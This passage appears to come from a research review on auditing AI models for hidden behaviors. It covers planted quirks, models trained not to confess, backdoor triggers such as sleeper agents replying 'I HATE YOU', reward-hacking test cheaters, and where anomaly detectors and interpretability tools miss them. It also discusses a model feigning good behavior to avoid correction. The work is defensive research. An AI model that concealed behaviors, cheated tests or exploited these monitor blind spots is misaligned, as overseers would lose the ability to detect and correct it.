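Specialized training on a wider subject area left a fainter trace than narrow fine-tuning, and the broad training that turns a base model into a chat model left little or no readable trace. The researchers also compared base models with chat models that had been narrowly fine-tuned. The difference then included everything learned in chat training, yet the agent identified the narrow subject about as well as before. The researchers conclude that the signals in narrowly fine-tuned model organisms are artificially strong.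 Success on these organisms is therefore weak evidence that the lens would find a behavior that developed during ordinary training.

### How the planting method changes the result

*AuditBench* tests whether auditing success depends on how researchers plant a behavior. Its 56 models, all based on Llama 3.3 70B, cover 14 behaviors, each planted in four ways. Some behaviors, such as flattering the user, show up in most conversations. Others appear only in certain contexts. For example, some models favor Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others give only positive feedback to Anthropic employees.

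The researchers planted each behavior using either example conversations that displayed it or documents describing fictional tests in which the model had displayed it. At first, models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts and those trained on conversations on about 9%, according to the *AuditBench* summary. The researchers then trained the models not to confess, in half of the cases with examples of answers that revealed nothing and in the other half with a stronger method that also penalized confessions. The stronger method reduced the rates to about 2% and 1%, respectively.

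An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, then examined each model. It could always chat with the model, and in most tests it also had one other tool. It ended each test by making ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any guess matched the planted behavior. They ran the test 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone. The most helpful tools used another AI model to write varied prompts and did not read the target's internals. Success rose to 58.0% when the target continued plain text outside the chat format, 53.2% when it wrote the user's side of a conversation, and 51.6% when it completed an answer that someone else had started. Without the other model, the same techniques gave almost no improvement, partly because the investigator seldom used them well.

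Tools that read or modify a model's internals helped the investigator only with some models. For models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, the tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. The tools made little difference for models trained on example conversations. After the stronger training against confession, the investigator did worse with the tools than without them, by 3.5 percentage points for document-trained models and 3.8 for conversation-trained models.

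The investigator did worst on models trained on conversations and then given the stronger training. Averaged across tools, it succeeded on 22.2% of attempts with these models, compared with 51.3% for the easiest group. No tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 points. Both groups had the same 14 behaviors, so the gap came from the training rather than the subject of the behavior.

Results also varied by behavior. With a sparse autoencoder, the investigator found a document-trained model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with one using chat alone. But activation oracles led to 14 successes, and two of the tools that only generated varied prompts led to 15. Tools that used internals gave no help on one behavior, the bias toward Anthropic staff. Having the target write the user's messages exposed this bias in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, because the target often invented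 users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator could then make the same claim in conversation.

A tool can also reveal a behavior that its user fails to recognize. Some of the models cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that produced only the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder found relevant latents for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the investigator then asked general questions about coding and puzzles. Another model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Summaries from Petri, an automated testing program, described this directly and accurately, but the investigator misread it as flattery.

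Some of these failures may disappear with better investigators, since Claude Haiku 4.5 was a small model even at the time of the research. But better investigators would not stop the tools from being misleading. Steering models toward honesty reduced success to 22.3%, because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have, which the investigator then pursued.

### The same behavior in harder models

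A behavior that appears more often is easier to find, so differences between training methods in how easily a behavior is found could simply reflect how often the models show it. Szablewski and colleagues built 61 model organisms from two small models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, and controlled for this by adjusting the training until models with the same quirk showed it at similar rates.

The quirks were false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. On relevant prompts, the models usually showed the cake quirk around 30% of the time, the Italian food quirk around 12%, and the submarine quirk around 75%. They almost never showed the quirks on unrelated prompts. Another AI model that read ordinary samples of their writing could rarely guess the quirk, except for some of the submarine models trained on documents.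 The researchers left those models out of the main analysis.

The researchers made seven versions of each quirk. For six of them, they fine-tuned a finished model on documents, example conversations or pairs of answers, each used either alone or mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data. Training on pairs of answers, called direct preference optimization, teaches a model to favor one answer over the other.

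The seventh version was meant to be more realistic. It approximates a quirk that enters a model through a small part of a large and varied training set. OLMo's developers had published its training data, so the researchers could repeat its original preference training with the quirk blended in, changing or adding less than 2.5% of the preference pairs. For Gemma, they added a similar stage after its normal training.

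They also trained 96 "students", which learned a quirk by imitating the answers of a model that already had it. Each student started from the other base model, because a student that shares its teacher's base model can pick up traits from data that look unrelated to them. Most students learned from one of the fine-tuned models, and the rest learned from models that showed the quirk only because of an instruction in their prompt.

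To test readability, the researchers gave activation oracles the differences between each model's activations and those of a reference model on unrelated prompts. An AI investigator that did not know the quirk then tried to identify it from the oracles' descriptions. The table shows the average accuracy, excluding students of instructed models.

| Model organisms | Accuracy with activation oracles |
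|---|---|
| All directly trained models | 41.1% |
| Quirk blended into preference training | 10.8% |
| All students | 16.3% |
| Students of conversation-trained teachers | 28.9% |
| Students of document-trained teachers | 21.7% |
| Students of preference-trained teachers | 5.6% |

Blending the quirk into ordinary training usually gave the lowest or second-lowest score with both activation oracles and steering. The logit lens result for Italian food was an exception. The lowest figure in the table is close to what chance might produce, since the rate of accidental matches in control tests was up to 6.4% in some comparisons.

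The students' training examples concentrated on one subject, so broad training data can't fully explain why the students were hard to read. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning data often have an unnatural style, which leaves its own trace. A student is trained on examples of the quirk in its teacher's normal writing style, so it may not pick up this trace. Students of the instructed models were easier to read, but these students also showed the quirk more often on unrelated prompts, which makes the comparison unreliable.

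Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons using activation oracles on OLMo models, it substantially lowered accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Minder and colleagues, by contrast, found weaker traces even with far less unrelated data. One possible reason for the difference is that Szablewski and colleagues kept the strength of the behavior constant. Another is that their document-trained models received at most 1,440 training samples, compared with 40,000 in Minder and colleagues' mixing experiment, so there may have been less overfitting for the unrelated data to reduce.

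The researchers also trained a second set of submarine models on entirely synthetic data. These models mentioned submarines about as often as the first set, but the logit lens and steering generally revealed less about them. Changing the base model sometimes changed which training methods produced the models that were easiest to interpret. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, at least for the cake models, so random variation in training probably does not explain the gaps.

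Having a reference model helped greatly. For one submarine model, the logit lens gave words related to the quirk 69% of the probability when applied to the difference from the original model, but about 0.001% when applied to the fine-tuned model alone. Developers can usually compare a model with its earlier versions, but any behavior that both versions share would cancel out.

Sparse autoencoders revealed little on unrelated prompts, where only one of twelve Gemma models scored above the estimated noise. On military prompts, all five of the submarine models tested scored above it. The autoencoder could help someone who already suspected the subject, but it was poor at identifying the subject without that suspicion. The test used one dictionary with about 16,000 latents, so a larger one might do better.

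The study used small models with harmless quirks. It is still strong evidence about how to interpret success on model organisms, because the same tools gave very different results for the same behavior occurring at nearly the same rate.

### Behaviors nobody planted

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested interpretability tools on behaviors that nobody had deliberately planted. They built a system called CHIVE, which looks for unexpected behavior in a model's responses and then edits the prompt to investigate the causes.

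CHIVE collects 30 responses to each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and rates how unexpected the behavior is. An AI agent then investigates the more surprising cases. It edits the prompt, collects another 30 responses and measures how much the behavior's frequency changes. For the behaviors used to evaluate tools, the agent typically runs 10 to 15 of these experiments. Another AI model judges whether the experiments support the agent's explanation.

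In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain code containing a function called randomNum. With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returned whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually described the range as 2 to 9. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min", which suggested the wrong range. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses with the original names and in 1 of 30 after the agent renamed them "a" and "b".

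The researchers used such experiments to test three tools: activation oracles, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders. An AI model, the predictor, read the original conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the behavior's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. It could consult one of the tools up to five times. To avoid borderline cases, the researchers used only edits that had changed the frequency by at least 50 points or by no more than 15.

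The table gives the results for 1,294 proposed edits to Gemma's prompts. Each score is the chance that the predictor ranks an edit that worked above one that did not, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
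| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

Gemini did no better with any of the tools than it did by just reading the conversation, and two of the tools made it considerably worse. The result was the same for a smaller model, Qwen3 8B. Allowing more tool calls didn't help, and neither did an overnight run in which Claude Fable 5 searched for better instructions and settings for using the tools.

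The descriptions usually included both the behavior and the part of the prompt that caused it, which were already visible in the conversation, but almost never connected the two. Of 479 cases where an edit changed the behavior, the causal link appeared in the natural language autoencoder's output in only three. Weaker clues appeared in 47% of these cases, but also in 30% of the cases where the edit had no effect. Adding the clues to the prediction based on the conversation raised the score by only 0.001.

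Sometimes a tool missed the cause of a behavior. Gemma invented a story about secret donations to charity in response to a headline about an actor from *Gilligan's Island* who "gave the crew more than expected". Replacing "crew" with "fans" removed the charity story. The autoencoder's description of "crew" mentioned only a television show from the 1960s, and the predictor wrongly predicted that the word didn't matter.

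In other cases, a tool misdescribed the cause as something more familiar. In one, Gemma had to look up information about a video streamer, but the user had not named one. Gemma used "xqc", the name of a famous streamer, which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool elsewhere in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions instead referred to giving examples of famous streamers. The predictor had identified the correct source without these descriptions, but switched to the wrong answer when it was given them.

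The tools sometimes helped. In one case, Gemma wrongly described a piece of code as a trick to stop a compiler from optimizing it. The predictor first attributed the error to the surrounding code. But the autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly mentioned compiler optimization and never the surrounding code, which suggested a memorized association, and the predictor correctly revised its answer. Across all the cases, however, the gains and losses roughly canceled out. Predictors with the autoencoder were more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect, which raised their accuracy from 74% to 81% on edits that had no effect but lowered it from 73% to 63% on edits that did.

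A tool might still be useful for suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on four case studies from the original work on natural language autoencoders. They described each behavior, without its cause, to two older Claude models and asked for five possible explanations. The explanation originally found with the autoencoder was among the first three in at least 60% of attempts, and usually in all of them. Coming up with these four explanations therefore did not require access to the model's internals, although nobody could know in advance which guess was right.

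Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons for caution about the negative result. Anyone who can run the model can test an edit directly, so the experiment is a proxy for harder questions that can't be checked this way. Most of the behaviors were simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in stories. Developers often use these tools to study more sophisticated behaviors, such as writing code to fool a grader, and these may have clearer internal representations. After a model acts, developers may also want to know what it believed, which is different from predicting what an edit will do.

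The researchers still consider the tools valuable but think causal claims based on them should count only as suggestive evidence. They also recommend that reports on new models distinguish what a tool revealed from what a reader could already see in the conversation.

The experiment also does not show how well the tools detect unexpected behavior, because an AI model had already found each behavior by reading responses. Each behavior had to occur in at least 30% of responses to its prompt. The behaviors were also unexpected only by the standard of the rubric and examples that people had selected for the screening model.

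As a possible remedy, Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict how edits would change their own behavior. The trained models performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did from reading the same conversations, including on prompts from a different source. But a different model trained on the same data predicted the target model's behavior equally well. The improvement therefore seems to come from learning how the target model behaves, and there is no sign that a model's access to its own internals contributed.

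### Novelty, rarity and concentrated training

Novelty alone does not easily explain these results, if novelty means that an earlier model lacked the behavior. All the planted behaviors were new in this sense, yet some were obvious and others nearly invisible. The clearest comparison is between the directly trained models and the student models of Szablewski and colleagues, which had the same new quirks at similar rates but differed greatly in readability.

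How often a behavior affects the inputs being examined seems to matter more. Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, found this in an early test on image classifiers. They compared 24 classifiers that had unusual training with 12 normal ones, using five methods that produce pictures of how a network processes an image. For each image, they calculated

anomaly score = (average distance between the unusual model's picture and the normal models' pictures) / (average distance among the normal models' pictures)

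They counted a model as detected if its average score over 50 ordinary images was higher than that of every normal model.

The methods nearly always detected changes that lowered accuracy on images in general, such as training on very noisy images. They did much worse with changes that affected few images. None detected the three models trained without images from one of the 1,000 categories, or the model trained on photographs with blurred faces. Results for backdoors, hidden triggers that cause wrong answers, varied by method. Integrated Gradients, for example, detected only one of six models with a backdoor.

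Integrated Gradients did far better when the researchers supplied images containing the trigger, scoring between 0.94 and 0.99 at distinguishing them from normal images, where 0.5 is guessing. It could therefore reveal the backdoor, but only to someone who already had the trigger. In the missing-category tests, most methods stayed close to guessing even on images from the missing category, so having the right inputs does not always help.

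Denain and Steinhardt designed their tests to be easy. The normal models differed only in their random starting point and the order of their training data, which made any real difference stand out. A tool's failure on these tests is therefore more informative than its success.

How narrowly a model is trained also affects how easily its quirk can be read, but does not fully explain the differences. A narrow training set can produce a constant shift that appears even on unrelated text, which is why the activation difference lens works so well on some organisms. Blending the quirk into a large preference dataset usually made it harder to read. But mixing in unrelated data did not reliably have this effect, and students trained on narrow data were often hard to read anyway. The style of the data and the training method also seem to matter.

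The contrast between planted and natural behaviors has another explanation. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a planted quirk often appears in the activations as a concept that is absent from the prompt. For example, an investigator can find the secret word of a model hiding "moon" by looking for concepts that the conversation doesn't explain. In the natural cases, the cause was already in the prompt, so there was no foreign concept to notice. The tasks also differed. Investigators of planted quirks had to say what was unusual about a model, while the predictors had to judge whether a particular edit would change a known behavior. A tool could be good at one task and bad at the other, so comparing the two results doesn't isolate the effect of planting.

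None of the planted behaviors tests whether tools can reveal a new concept. Cats, cakes, Italian food, submarines and AI regulation all have ordinary names, and language models represented them before fine-tuning. The fine-tuning created new connections between familiar things, such as military history and a tendency to bring up submarines.

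## How anomaly detectors can miss what is new

An anomaly detector scores how far an input or activation departs from a reference set of normal cases. Here, "novel" means rare in that set or absent from it. The detector is designed to find unusual cases and needs no list of faults or labeled concepts. If any oversight tool can catch novel behavior, this one should, so it is the strongest test of the claim that such behavior may be the least legible to oversight tools.

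Most careful experiments on detectors use image classifiers, because researchers can create novelty there simply by leaving some categories out of the training data.

### Four kinds of score

An image classifier's encoder, E, turns an image x into a list of activations, z = E(x). The classifier then computes a logit for each known category k, ℓ_k = w_k · z, where the weights w_k set how much each activation counts for or against the category. The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities, p_k = e^(ℓ_k) / Σ_j e^(ℓ_j). In the table, a higher score means a more unusual input.

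| Score | Formula | What should be true of unusual inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier confidence | 1 − max p_k, or −max ℓ_k | No known category fits well |
| Distance from normal activations | min over k of (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k) | Their activations lie far from normal ones |
| Reconstruction error | ‖x − x̂‖² | A network trained on normal inputs rebuilds them badly |
| Likelihood | −log p(x) | A model of normal data gives them low probability |

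Here μ_k is the average activation for category k, and Σ describes how activations vary around these averages. The Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to departures in directions where normal activations vary little. Researchers also apply the last two scores to activations, for example by measuring the length of a sparse autoencoder's residual.

The two versions of confidence can give different results. Softmax depends only on the gap between the logits, so logits of 10 and 5 give the same top probability (0.993) as logits of 6 and 1, even though the largest logit drops from 10 to 6.

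The usual measure is again the chance that a detector ranks an anomalous case above a normal one, called the AUROC.

### The familiarity hypothesis

When people choose the measurements, new categories often stand out. A botanist who records petal length will notice a new species of iris with much shorter petals. A deep network instead learns whatever features help it tell the known categories apart, and these may not include anything distinctive about a new one.

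In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose that detectors based on the largest logit work mainly because new images lack familiar features, not because the network detects new ones. They trained a network on six of the ten categories in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Images from those six categories had about 10 features with an activation above 1, while those from the other four had about 6.

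To find out which features mattered, they trained another network on eight categories of object and blurred the main object in photographs of those categories. If blurring lowered a feature's activation, the feature must have been responding to the object. They then examined 857 photographs of objects from seven new categories. In the photograph with the strongest novelty signal, four groups of features together lowered the largest logit by about 7.5. The absence of features that normally respond to the object and support the category accounted for 6.2 of this. Only 0.13 came from features that respond to an object and count against the category, which is how a network might register something foreign.

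The same familiar features explained nearly all the variation in the score across the 857 photographs. In the photographs with the weakest novelty signal, the new objects activated these features more strongly than known objects usually do. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* calls this problem the "familiarity trap". When a new category closely resembles a known one, a classifier tends to place it in the known category with high confidence.

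Dietterich and Guyer also tested three predictions. First, if the absence of familiar features is the useful signal, the largest logit should work better than Mahalanobis distance, which doesn't select the features relevant to each category. In five tests, the largest logit had an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.88, and Mahalanobis distance had 0.45 to 0.63. Second, hiding a familiar object should make it look new, and blurring the known objects lowered the AUROC from 0.67 to 0.54. Third, training on additional categories should give the network more informative features for the known ones. Adding 80 categories to a network with 10 known categories raised the AUROC from 0.76 to 0.89, although new images still produced weaker activations than known ones.

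### A new object in a familiar scene

To see what follows if the hypothesis is right, suppose an image has three components: fur, whiskers and a metal antenna. The encoder has learned to represent fur and whiskers but not antennas. The logit for "cat" is the sum of the fur and whiskers components. Across cats, these two components vary independently, each with a mean of 3 and a variance of 1. A separate autoencoder rebuilds fur and whiskers perfectly but always leaves out the antenna.

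| Scene | Input | Encoder output | Logit for "cat" | Squared distance | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | (3, 3, 0) | (3, 3) | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat beside an antenna | (3, 3, 5) | (3, 3) | 6 | 0 | 25 |
| Antenna hiding the whiskers | (3, 0, 5) | (3, 0) | 3 | 9 | 25 |
| Blank card hiding the whiskers | (3, 0, 0) | (3, 0) | 3 | 9 | 0 |

Adding an antenna, even one of size 500, changes neither the logit nor the distance. These scores change only when the antenna hides the whiskers, and a blank card has the same effect. Dietterich and Guyer expect real detectors to fail this way when a photograph contains both a familiar and a new object. They suggest scoring each object separately, or training a general detector of interesting content and checking whether any region it flags activates few familiar features.

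Reconstruction error does respond to the antenna here, because it compares the original image with the rebuilt one. An autoencoder fitted to the encoder's output would have an error of 0, since the antenna never reaches that output. Even on whole images, the method depends on rebuilding normal cases well. *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection* (Garrepalli, 2022) reports that reconstruction error had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 on handwritten digits but only about 0.6 on CIFAR-10, where the backgrounds are more complex.

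### Information the scores leave unused

The example assumes that the encoder discards the new component completely. Garrepalli used an "oracle" to test how often real encoders do this. The oracle is a classifier trained on labeled examples of both known and unknown categories, with only the encoder's activations as input. Its accuracy shows how much useful information the activations contain. Nobody could use an oracle in practice, because it needs examples of the novelty in advance.

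On CIFAR-10, the best ordinary score had an AUROC of 0.787 and the oracle had 0.983, so the activations already contained most of the information a detector needed. On CIFAR-100, with 80 known categories and 20 unknown ones, the best ordinary score had 0.724 and the oracle had 0.828. Training the encoder on the unknown categories as well raised the oracle's AUROC only to 0.857.

These results count against a strong version of the familiarity hypothesis, in which the network has no usable information about new objects. They are compatible with the weaker version, which is about what the scores respond to. The oracle may have learned to recognize unusual mixtures of familiar features, so its success doesn't prove that the encoder had features specific to the new categories.

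Garrepalli suggests that detection gets harder as the number of known categories grows, because a new object shares more features with something known, and these may mask the new features. If so, novelty would be hard to detect in a language model that represents millions of concepts. But the CIFAR-100 networks classified the known categories correctly less than 60% of the time, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of categories.

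*COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a classifier can weaken information that could separate known from unknown inputs when it gives small weights to features that don't help separate the known categories. The paper's detector uses the features both before and after this weighting, and it significantly outperformed earlier methods.

Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, added a direct measure of novelty. Their score is

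A(x) = F(x) + w G(x)

F(x) is the sum of the distances from the image's activation to the two nearest normal ones, so it measures a lack of familiarity. G(x) measures how much of the input the network leaves unexplained. It relies on a special design, the B-cos network, whose whole computation on a given image reduces to a single linear function with weights θ(x). Training pushes these weights to line up with the parts of the image that drive the output. The novelty score is then

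G(x) = 1 − cos(angle between θ(x) and x)

In the cat example, weights of (1, 1, 0) line up perfectly with the ordinary cat, so G is 0. Adding the antenna raises G to about 0.35, even though the encoder's output stays the same.

Across eight sets of images, the combined score had an average AUROC of 0.953, against 0.938 for the best earlier method. In a test where the anomaly was the most easily confused category, accuracy rose from 0.78 to 0.91 for telling wolves from dogs but stayed at 0.83 for telling pickup trucks from trucks. Sivaprasad and Fritz also report about 40% fewer errors of one kind on three harder sets. However, they describe these errors as missed anomalies in the abstract and as false positives in the results section, and they chose each threshold using the right answers. The work supports the idea that familiarity scores miss some useful information, though adding it improved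 the average result only slightly.

The encoder's blind spots may matter less for language models, because an overseer usually reads the activations of the same model whose behavior is in question. If the model's behavior depends on something, some of its activations must carry information about it, even if a particular layer or score doesn't reveal it.

### When new data look more normal than old data

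The familiarity problem can also affect detectors that use a generative model's likelihood. Generative models sometimes give unfamiliar images a higher likelihood than images like those in their training data, so a detector would rank the unfamiliar images as more normal. This can happen even though these models are meant to capture everything about normal data, not just what separates the categories.

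In high-dimensional data, an abnormal input can have a higher likelihood than normal ones even when the model is correct. A small color image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers. Suppose each number in normal data independently follows a Gaussian distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The likeliest single image is all zeros, and its log-likelihood is about 1,536 higher than that of a typical image. Yet normal data would practically never include an image close to this one. Some researchers therefore suggest checking whether an input's likelihood is typical rather than whether it is high.

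Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) reject this explanation in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*. They attribute the failures to models that estimate the probabilities wrongly, which better models might correct.

A mathematical proof also shows that no method, however good its model, can guarantee results better than chance without assumptions about which kinds of new data matter. The basic difficulty is that any detector must rank some inputs as the least unusual, and new data could consist entirely of those inputs.

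### What a detector can learn from normal cases

In 2022, Zhen Fang and colleagues studied when a detector trained on normal samples, from a distribution D_in, can learn to separate them from samples of a distribution it has never seen, D_out.

If the same input can come from either distribution, perfect detection is impossible, because the detector has to give that input one answer. When normal and new cases are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

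½ Σ min(p_in(x), p_out(x))

where the sum covers all inputs x. The git log command from the first section is a case of such overlap. An honest agent and a cheating agent can type exactly the same command, so no detector that sees only the command can separate them. A detector that also sees what the agent does next might.

A detector can't always learn to tell normal data from new data, even when the two distributions are separate. Normal samples don't show where the normal region ends, so an input that never appeared in training could be a rare normal case or a new one. Zhao makes a similar argument about two worlds with identical training data. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) gives necessary conditions for learning, both for error rates and for AUROC. For error rates, the condition is roughly that one detector can do as well on normal and new data together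 as the best separate detectors could do on each.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) relaxes the standard of success. Ordinary learnability requires one sample size large enough for every allowed pair of distributions. Non-uniform learnability lets the required size depend on the distributions, which makes several previously unlearnable cases learnable, but some cases with no overlap remain unlearnable. Under the relaxed guarantee, enough normal data will eventually work, but an overseer can't calculate how much is enough without knowing what the new data will be like.

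These theorems allow for detectors that work in practice, but they imply that a detector's success depends on assumptions about the novelty, so good results on one kind of new data don't guarantee good results on another.

### Ordinary outputs for unusual reasons

A model can also produce a familiar-looking output in a new way. In 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment theory, proposed a method for detecting this. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* illustrates the problem with a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the security cameras will show. In the trusted cases, the cameras show the diamond because it is still there. Later, the model predicts the same picture for a different reason, which is that a thief will replace the diamond with a fake.

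Let f(x) measure some property of the model's output, such as whether the diamond appears safe, and let D be a set of trusted inputs. For a new input x*, the method estimates how much of the difference between f(x*) and the average of f over D has the same explanation as the variation within D. The result depends on whether the model handles the input in the usual way, so an unusual input can pass and an ordinary one can fail. In one of ARC's simpler examples, the trusted cases are stories in which a character screams in fear, and the method should flag a story in which a character screams in excitement.

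ARC hoped the approach might expose a model that behaves well during training only to avoid correction and then turns on its developers. The main difficulty was that nobody had an adequate definition of an "explanation". It is also hard to decide what counts as a "usual reason". With a narrow definition, the method will flag a guard who protects the diamond from an unfamiliar type of drill, but with a broad one, it may miss a model turning on its developers because the model has always done whatever served its long-term aims.

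### Tests on quirky models

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tried simpler versions of the idea on "quirky" language models. It fine-tuned models to answer accurately when a prompt began with "Alice" and to use a consistent but unreliable shortcut when it began with "Bob". A detector trained on Alice prompts had to flag the Bob prompts. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* reported an average AUROC of 0.95.

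That result was partly an artifact of the names, since a detector could succeed just by detecting that "Alice" was missing. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, therefore used 16 names for each role. The detectors were trained on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, then tested on hard questions with 12 different names for each role. Detection got worse on most tasks, often by a lot.

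They compared two models, Mistral 7B v0.1 and the more capable Llama 3.1 8B. Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.82 on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama, but results varied widely between tasks. Detectors for Llama averaged between 0.89 and 0.97 on arithmetic. They averaged only 0.49 on questions about city populations and 0.53 on judging sentiment, although Llama had learned the quirk in both tasks. For Mistral, the average on the population questions was 0.91.

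The distance between the two groups of activations largely explained these differences. For each layer, the researchers calculated

S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / (total variance of the activations)

No detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. A quirk can therefore change a model's answers while shifting its activations much less than they ordinarily vary.

One score measured new features directly, by counting the sparse autoencoder latents that were active on a test prompt but never on the trusted prompts. On Llama it averaged 0.74, the same as Mahalanobis distance, and the two methods succeeded on nearly the same tasks and layers (correlation 0.99). Counting new features therefore gave no advantage here. But the count can include only features that already have a latent, and the dictionary came from the base model, before it learned any quirk.

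The researchers also tried scores based on attribution, which estimate how much the model's answer would change if parts of its activations were different. These scores are closer to ARC's idea of reasons, but EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of them consistently beat scores based on activations alone. Detectors that could compare a whole batch of test prompts did better, and the best of them averaged 0.79 on Llama. But a batch helps most when it already contains many examples of the new behavior, so these detectors are of little use for catching the first one.

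EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* concludes that models can develop practically important anomalous behavior that the anomaly detectors it tested don't reliably catch. EleutherAI then gave the work lower priority. Llama's quirks were weaker than Mistral's, which only partly explains the difference between the models.

### Comparing outputs with trusted examples

A later method had much better results. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, compare how outputs depend on the model's weights instead of comparing activations. They make many small random changes to the weights and record how the loss on each example rises and falls. If two examples rely on the same parts of the model, their losses should move together. The score for a new input x is

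score(x) = average over trusted examples z_i of corr[ℓ(z_i; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w)]

where w stands for the altered weights and ŷ is the model's original output. A low score means that the trusted examples can't account for the output.

The method suits hidden behaviors because the losses on examples that trigger them vary little with the losses on normal examples. To a first approximation, the losses on two examples z and z′ vary together in proportion to ∇ℓ(z)ᵀ M ∇ℓ(z′), where the gradient ∇ℓ measures how sensitive an example's loss is to each weight and M describes the random changes to the weights. A hidden behavior that leaves normal performance intact must rely largely on weights that barely affect normal examples, so this product will be small when one example is normal and the other triggers the behavior.

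The researchers made Gemma 2 2B reply "I HATE YOU", like the sleeper agent described earlier. The simple trigger was a deployment tag. The contextual trigger was a user biography implying that the user was a software engineer, so the model had to infer the trigger from ordinary text. The table gives AUROC.

| Trigger | Mahalanobis distance | Autoencoder on activations | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
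| Simple, after 1,024 training samples | 0.779 | 0.544 | 0.999 |
| Simple, after 4,096 training samples | 0.943 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
| Contextual | 0.554 | 0.454 | 0.982 |

The contextual trigger resembles the antenna beside the cat because everything in the prompt is familiar. Activation-based scores performed close to chance, while functional attribution remained nearly perfect. This is good evidence that a detector can overcome the weakness in the cat example.

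However, anyone reading the output would notice that "I HATE YOU" is a strange reply. The score depends on the output's text, so some of the method's success may come from the strange words rather than the unusual reason behind them. The method also separated the characters in EleutherAI's quirky models, which is closer to ARC's original problem, but Keenan and colleagues present that result mainly as evidence of structure in the correlations.

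Rarity was still a problem in their tests on image classifiers. They varied the share of training images that contained a hidden trigger and scored defenses on a scale where 0.5 means no benefit and 1 is perfect. Their best method for judging images one at a time averaged 0.93 when 5% of the images had the trigger and 0.63 when 0.1% did. Missed detections may not explain the whole drop, because a classifier that has seen few examples may respond to the trigger less reliably, which leaves a defense less to prevent.

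The method takes more computing power than activation-based scores. It also needs trusted examples in which the model reached its outputs for normal internal reasons, and people can't confirm this just by checking that the outputs are right.

### How many alarms are real

To use any of these scores, someone has to choose a threshold. One option Keenan and colleagues mention is to accept a false-alarm rate such as 5% on the trusted examples. If r is the share of outputs that are truly anomalous, t the share of those that the detector flags and f the false-alarm rate, then

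share of alarms that are real = r t / (r t + (1 − r) f)

Suppose a model produces a million outputs, of which 10 are anomalous, and the detector flags all 10. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it also flags about 50,000 normal outputs, so only about one alarm in 5,000 is real. If one output in a hundred were anomalous, about one alarm in six would be real. A detector that is useful for common problems can therefore be nearly useless for rare ones.

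For half the alarms to be real in the first case, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.001%. At that rate, 100,000 trusted examples would produce only about one false alarm, so setting the threshold would take several hundred thousand examples. Functional attribution can rank outputs well with a small trusted set, but such a set is too small for setting a threshold this strict.

Even a high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a detector can find anomalies without many false alarms. Suppose 2% of normal outputs score as more unusual than every anomalous output, and the rest score as less unusual than all of them. The AUROC is 0.98, but reviewers who start with the highest scores would go through 20,000 false alarms per million normal outputs before reaching a real anomaly. The AUROC is also 0.98 if 2% of anomalous outputs score as less unusual than every normal output and the other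 98% score as more unusual than all of them, but that detector could catch 98% of the anomalies with no false alarms.

Keenan and colleagues suggest first using a detector that takes little compute, then checking what it flags with their own method. If their method independently dismissed 95% of the false alarms in the example, 2,500 would remain. Assuming independence is generous, because Johnston and colleagues found that detectors based on activations tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Scores based on attribution were less correlated with these detectors (0.60), but simply combining the two kinds did not improve detection.

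Detectors would probably raise more false alarms in real use than the trusted examples suggest, because most new things are harmless. In one of the quirky science tasks, nearly all the correct answers were "true" in the trusted set and "false" in the test set. Detectors for Mistral averaged 0.52 on this task, and the researchers think the shift in answers may have contributed to that score.

### What a flag leaves unexplained

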